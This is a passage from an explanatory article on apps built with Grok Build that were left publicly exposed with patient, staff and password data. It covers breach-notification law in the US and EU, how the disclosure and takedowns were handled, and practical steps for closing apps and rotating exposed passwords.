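SpaceXSI's legal duties depend on its relationship with the organisation. If it acts as a processor, the GDPR requires a contract, and SpaceXSI must tell the controller about any breach it learns of without undue delay. HIPAA places a similar duty on business associates, with a limit of 60 days. henry reports that Ars Technica could not get a clear answer on whether the company would notify the other affected customers. If SpaceXSI knows that a particular hospital's records are open, the law may require it to notify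 that hospital. However, it could argue that the customer's own setting made the records public and that its systems worked as designed.

HHS's guidance gives that argument some support. If a contract leaves access settings to the customer, HHS will take this into account, and a host isn't responsible for failures that are solely the customer's doing. But SpaceXSI would have difficulty arguing that an exposure was solely the customer's doing, because the company chose which setting came preselected.

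A recent European judgment could put more responsibility on platforms. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), a fake advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was a controller for the personal data in the advertisement. The court said the marketplace should have checked for sensitive data before publication and refused the advertisement unless the advertiser was the woman herself or had her explicit consent, or another exception applied.

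It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to Grok Build. The marketplace published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy and distribute them, whereas SpaceXSI can argue that it only hosts what its customers make, as a web host does. But SpaceXSI also helps apps reach an audience through banners on X and the Remix feature, and its model writes the app and processes much of the app's data. Checking for patient records before publication would be a heavy burden for an ordinary web host, but a lighter one for SpaceXSI, because its model has often already processed the records.

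### Passwords, shifts and job applications

The United States has no general federal law that requires a company to tell people about exposed data. Every state has its own breach law, and most of these laws cover only certain combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number. They don't normally cover a list of names and job titles, however long.

The passwords in the contractor's timesheet are more likely to fall under breach notification laws. The laws in California and New York cover a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account. California requires notice if an unauthorised person acquired the data, or if the business reasonably believes that someone did, while New York requires notice after unauthorised access alone. A contractor that knew only that Claroc had opened the page would therefore have a clearer duty in New York. Both states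 now give a business 30 days to notify people.

European regulators treat exposed passwords more seriously when they are readable than when they are protected. In one example from the European Data Protection Board, an attacker took the salted hashes of 1,200 users' passwords from a cooking website. The board considered the website didn't have to notify the regulator or the users, because the hashing was strong and the users went by pseudonyms. The timesheet had only 18 passwords, but anybody could read them, and the accounts belonged to employees of a real company. A European contractor would almost certainly have to report the exposure to the regulator and tell all 18 people.

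Storing passwords in plain text can count as a breach even if no outsider sees them. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million over passwords stored this way on its internal systems. The commission found, among other things, that Meta failed to report the problem in time.

The table shows how the rules apply to the main kinds of personal data that 凤凰网 and the other outlets describe. The entries assume that the records are real and that the app held nothing more sensitive than the coverage mentions.

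| Exposed data | Notice under US law | Notice under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care briefing | Probably, under HIPAA, if a covered hospital was responsible and the patient is identifiable | Regulator, and probably the patient |
| Hospital staff roster | Usually none | Regulator, unless a risk to staff is unlikely |
| Timesheet passwords | Likely in states that protect online logins | Regulator and the 18 account holders |
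| Firefighters' shifts | Usually none | Regulator, and the firefighters if the risk is high |
| Job applicants' names and emails | Usually none | Regulator, and the applicants if the risk is high |

Exposing the firefighters' shifts could put someone in more danger than exposing many of the account numbers that trigger a notice in the United States, but a state law with a fixed list of data types doesn't take that danger into account. The GDPR's requirements depend on the likely harm, so it can cover such a case, though it leaves the employer to judge how serious its own mistake was. The exposure of Tesla's scorecard of its technicians would probably require no notice in the United States, but in Europe it would have to be reported to the regulator unless the risk was negligible.

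### Inquiries, notices and lawsuits

None of the coverage, which runs to 13 November, mentions a regulator's inquiry, a breach notice or a lawsuit over the Grok Build apps. Januschewsky mentions a large Irish investigation of X that concerns Grok, but it began in February 2026, five months before the app builder existed.

A hospital could have done everything the law requires even though no public breach notice has appeared. HIPAA's 60-day deadline for notification had not passed by early December, and HHS's public list includes only breaches that affect at least 500 people, so a notice about one patient would never appear there. European regulators generally don't publish the reports they receive.

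Patients could sue more easily in Europe. HIPAA doesn't give patients a right to sue, so an American patient would have to rely on state law, and in federal court would also have to show concrete harm. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation. In 2023, after hackers took data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage. A patient whose results had been open to anyone might meet that test without proving that a stranger had read them, but someone would first have to tell the patient that the briefing had been online.

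## Disclosure, takedowns and what remained open

Claroc first told SpaceXSI about the open apps on Sunday 8 November 2026, two days before it published. According to KIberblick, Claroc wrote to the contact address in the company's security.txt, a file that many websites keep in a standard place to tell outsiders where to report security problems. The next day, Claroc reported another 22 apps built by staff at SpaceXSI and X. The total came to 24, so the first message probably named two.

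Nobody replied to Claroc's report. According to Januschewsky, someone in charge at Claroc then tagged Elon Musk and Matt Palmer, a manager who works on Grok, on X. (A Matt Palmer also reported the missing database rules in Lovable apps in 2025, but it's unclear from the coverage whether he is the same person.) Claroc still had no answer when it published its findings on Tuesday 10 November, though SpaceXSI gave a journalist its statement about private apps and staff defaults.

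SpaceXSI did not reply to Claroc's messages, but somebody there had probably read them, since The Hacker News reported on Wednesday, citing Claroc's researchers, that all 24 staff apps were offline. A reply might still have helped, because Claroc and SpaceXSI could then have agreed on when to publish and who would warn the other creators.

### What SpaceXSI left open

The 24 staff apps were fewer than one in a thousand of the open apps, and at most about 3% of the roughly 710 that Claroc rated high or critical. SpaceXSI did not take down other users' apps, which included the hospital roster, the fire service's rota and the timesheet with 18 passwords.

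There are decent reasons to treat customers' apps differently. An employer can close its own employees' apps without asking anyone, but a customer may have opened an app to others on purpose and may depend on it. The Hacker News describes the fire service's app as a live shift board. If SpaceXSI had switched it to "Only you" without warning, the crew would have lost access along with strangers.

These reasons don't apply to sending a warning. SpaceXSI can look up which apps are open and which account published each one, so it could ask every creator to confirm that strangers should have access. The creator of a game would ignore the message, but the garden centre's manager would learn that strangers could open her app, which she had no other way of knowing. Januschewsky, citing The Decoder, writes that the company did not promise to contact the affected creators.

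Claroc has been writing to the affected organisations itself since 10 November, but it identified only 30 outside SpaceXSI and X. Most of the affected businesses therefore probably won't get a letter. Some recipients may also ignore theirs, because an unexpected message about leaked data with a link to click looks like phishing, or like a sales pitch once they learn what Claroc sells.

Changing the preselected access setting would protect people who publish afterwards, but existing apps would stay open unless SpaceXSI changed their settings too. On 12 November Popular AI wrote that the available reporting had not established that the default had changed across the platform or that the other exposed apps were secure. 凤凰网 wrote the same day that the company had not announced what would happen to other users' apps. Both articles appeared within two days of Claroc's report, so they don't cover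 any changes made later in November.

### Publishing after two days

Two days is very short by the standards of security research. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws, normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Claroc's two days included a Sunday, so SpaceXSI had one full working day.

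Those longer periods give the maker time to write and test a fix, and users usually can't protect themselves until it is ready. Grok Build's users didn't have to wait for a fix, because they could close an app in a minute once someone told them about the problem. This is probably the best argument for publishing quickly.

Waiting would also have let the number of exposed apps grow. The 35,578 open apps had accumulated over 105 days, or about 340 a day. If one in ten held sensitive or internal material, that is about 34 a day, so a week's wait would have added around 240 and a 90-day wait around 3,000. Publication wouldn't have prevented all of these, because many people who build an app in a chat don't read security news. But those who did could also close the apps they had already published.

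Keeping quiet would not have hidden the method either, since the press had already explained it in October.

The Muse case may also have made Claroc less patient. Meta suspended sharing only after Claroc went public, so a security firm could reasonably conclude that publicity gets faster results than a private report. But SpaceXSI took down the staff apps within about three days of Claroc's first message. It might have dealt with the worst customer apps too if Claroc had sent it a list and waited a week.

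The case for waiting to publish is strongest for people who appear in the apps but did not make them. The intensive-care patient and the firefighters couldn't change any settings. After publication, many more people knew where to look, and the safety of the patient and firefighters depended on whether the app's creator happened to see the news. Claroc also had a commercial reason not to wait, because it stood to gain from the attention.

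The order of events is harder to defend than the speed, because Claroc began writing to the 30 organisations on the day it published. A hospital might have learned about its open app no sooner than anyone who wanted to search for it. Claroc could have written to the organisations a week earlier with little trouble. That would not have helped the many creators whom Claroc couldn't identify, and one of the 30 might have leaked the story. But the 30 included large employers, and Claroc already knew that their data was exposed.

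Claroc withheld the organisations' names, so someone with a grudge against a particular hospital won't learn from the report that it is worth searching for. This offers less protection against someone who wants secrets from any company, because Claroc explained its method and named the domain, and a patient searcher could find the same apps again.

### The limits Claroc set itself

Claroc's researchers say they did not sign in to other people's apps, change any data in them or use any of the passwords they found.

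These limits allow reading what a server sends to every visitor, but not using somebody else's account. Trying one of the timesheet's passwords would have shown whether it still worked, but it would have meant signing in as a real employee, which is illegal in many countries even if the password is publicly visible. Deleting a shift to test whether the fire service's app allowed it could have done real harm.

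So far the public has only Claroc's word for this. SpaceXSI could check much of it if it keeps detailed server logs, which should show Claroc's requests, including any attempts to sign in or change a record.

Even with these limits, the research intruded on some people's privacy. Somebody at Claroc evidently read enough of the intensive-care briefing to describe it. The Hacker News reports that the researchers loaded each app's first page once, so those who reviewed the apps by hand must have worked from saved copies or opened some apps again. Claroc may therefore still hold some of the exposed records. An organisation that gets a letter from Claroc should ask which records Claroc kept and when it will delete them.

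### Closing an app and checking that it is closed

Popular AI advises creators to list the apps they have published and the data in each one, then change the access setting to "Only you" or "Invited users" for any app with internal or personal data. The garden centre's manager would need "Invited users", because her fourteen staff have to see the planner.

Claroc tested "Only you" and unpublishing, and both kept strangers out. The coverage includes no similar test of "Invited users", so the manager has more reason than most to check for herself whether it keeps strangers out.

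She should do this in a private browser window while signed out. She is already signed in to Grok in her usual window, so the planner would open there under any of the three settings. A private window shows what a stranger would see. The data needs a separate check, which someone with a little technical knowledge can do by copying the address of a data request from the browser's developer tools and opening it in the private window.

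The mistake in Claroc's customer list let in any Google account, so a signed-out test would not have caught it. Finding it requires signing in with an account that nobody has invited, such as a friend's. But if the app is already set to "Only you" or "Invited users", Grok should turn the friend away before they reach the app's own sign-in. The test then confirms that the access setting works but doesn't check the app's sign-in code.

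That is good enough for a planner that only fourteen people use, but not for an app that has to stay open to anyone with the link, such as a booking page where customers sign in to see their own appointments. The owner of such an app can publish a copy with invented records, sign in with the outside account, and try to read, edit and delete another user's records. The real app should stay closed until all of those attempts fail on the copy.

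Even after a sign-in like the customer list's is repaired, the code would treat everyone the faulty version had let onto the team list as a genuine member. The owner therefore also has to check the list and remove anyone who doesn't belong, including the account used for the test.

Unpublishing is the better choice for an app that nobody needs. It is unclear whether unpublishing also deletes the records in the app's database. An employer should save a private copy of the app and its records before anyone deletes them, because it may need to know exactly whose data was exposed in order to meet its legal deadlines for notifying people.

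### Passwords and copies that remain

Changing the access setting can't recover anything earlier visitors copied, so the contractor would still need to replace the timesheet's 18 passwords. It should close the app first, because any new passwords it wrote into the same script while the page was still open would be published too.

The owner of an exposed API key also has to cancel it with the company that issued it, because moving the key into Grok's Secrets feature hides it from new visitors but leaves the old copies working. The issuer's usage records may show whether a stranger has used the key. Reading an exposed staff list, by contrast, leaves no trace outside the server's logs.

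An owner can look for copies by searching for the app's hostname, in quotation marks, on the main search engines, in web archives and on urlscan.io, where Claroc found saved Muse pages. While the app is open, searching urlscan.io is safer than submitting the address for a new scan, because a public scan would create another copy that strangers could find. Search engines and archives generally have a removal request form. Finding nothing is only mildly reassuring, because a copy on someone's laptop won't appear in any search.

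Grok's Remix feature may also have produced copies. If somebody remixed the timesheet, the new app could contain the same script, including the passwords, at an address the contractor doesn't know. Closing the original would presumably leave the remix open. The contractor would have to ask SpaceXSI whether any remixes exist, which is another reason to replace the passwords first.

The hostname will stay in the DNS archives, but this hardly matters for a closed app with a four-word name, because anyone who follows the record will be refused access. An app called "payroll" followed by a company's name reveals slightly more, so its owner might prefer to unpublish it and start again under a less descriptive name.

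### How an employer can find apps its staff made

According to KIberblick, Claroc advises organisations to start by finding out which AI app builders their people use. The easiest way is to ask, and to make clear that nobody will get into trouble for answering. A supervisor who built a rota app to save time has no reason to mention it if the last person who mentioned one got a warning.

Next, Claroc suggests searching passive DNS data for the builders' domains and opening the results in a private window. For Grok Build, the search would return tens of thousands of hostnames, many of which don't indicate who published the app. Checking them one by one would be slow, and the employer would see other organisations' private records. A program could instead load each page, look for the employer's name or email domain, and discard pages without a match before anyone reads them.

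The employer's network records are a better place to start. Filtering them for grok.me should give a much shorter list of apps that people at the company have opened. The list will miss apps that staff use only on their own phones, as firefighters might when checking their shifts at home. To find those, the employer still needs the passive DNS search or honest answers from staff.

Besides the test with an outside account, Claroc recommends searching each app's scripts for names, email addresses and passwords. Searching for the staff email domain is a quick way to find a list of colleagues. A text search would have found the timesheet's passwords in the script, but it won't find records that the app fetches from its database only after a click.

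Blocking grok.me on the office network would be a poor substitute for any of this. It would stop employees from opening the apps at work, but anyone outside the network could still open them. The employer would also lose an easy way to check what outsiders can see.

The employer may find an app but be unable to take it down, because the app belongs to the Grok account that published it, which could be an employee's private one. If that employee is on holiday or has left, the employer has to ask SpaceXSI to remove the app. Claroc's experience suggests sending the app's exact address and then continuing to check whether it still opens, because SpaceXSI may act on the message without replying.
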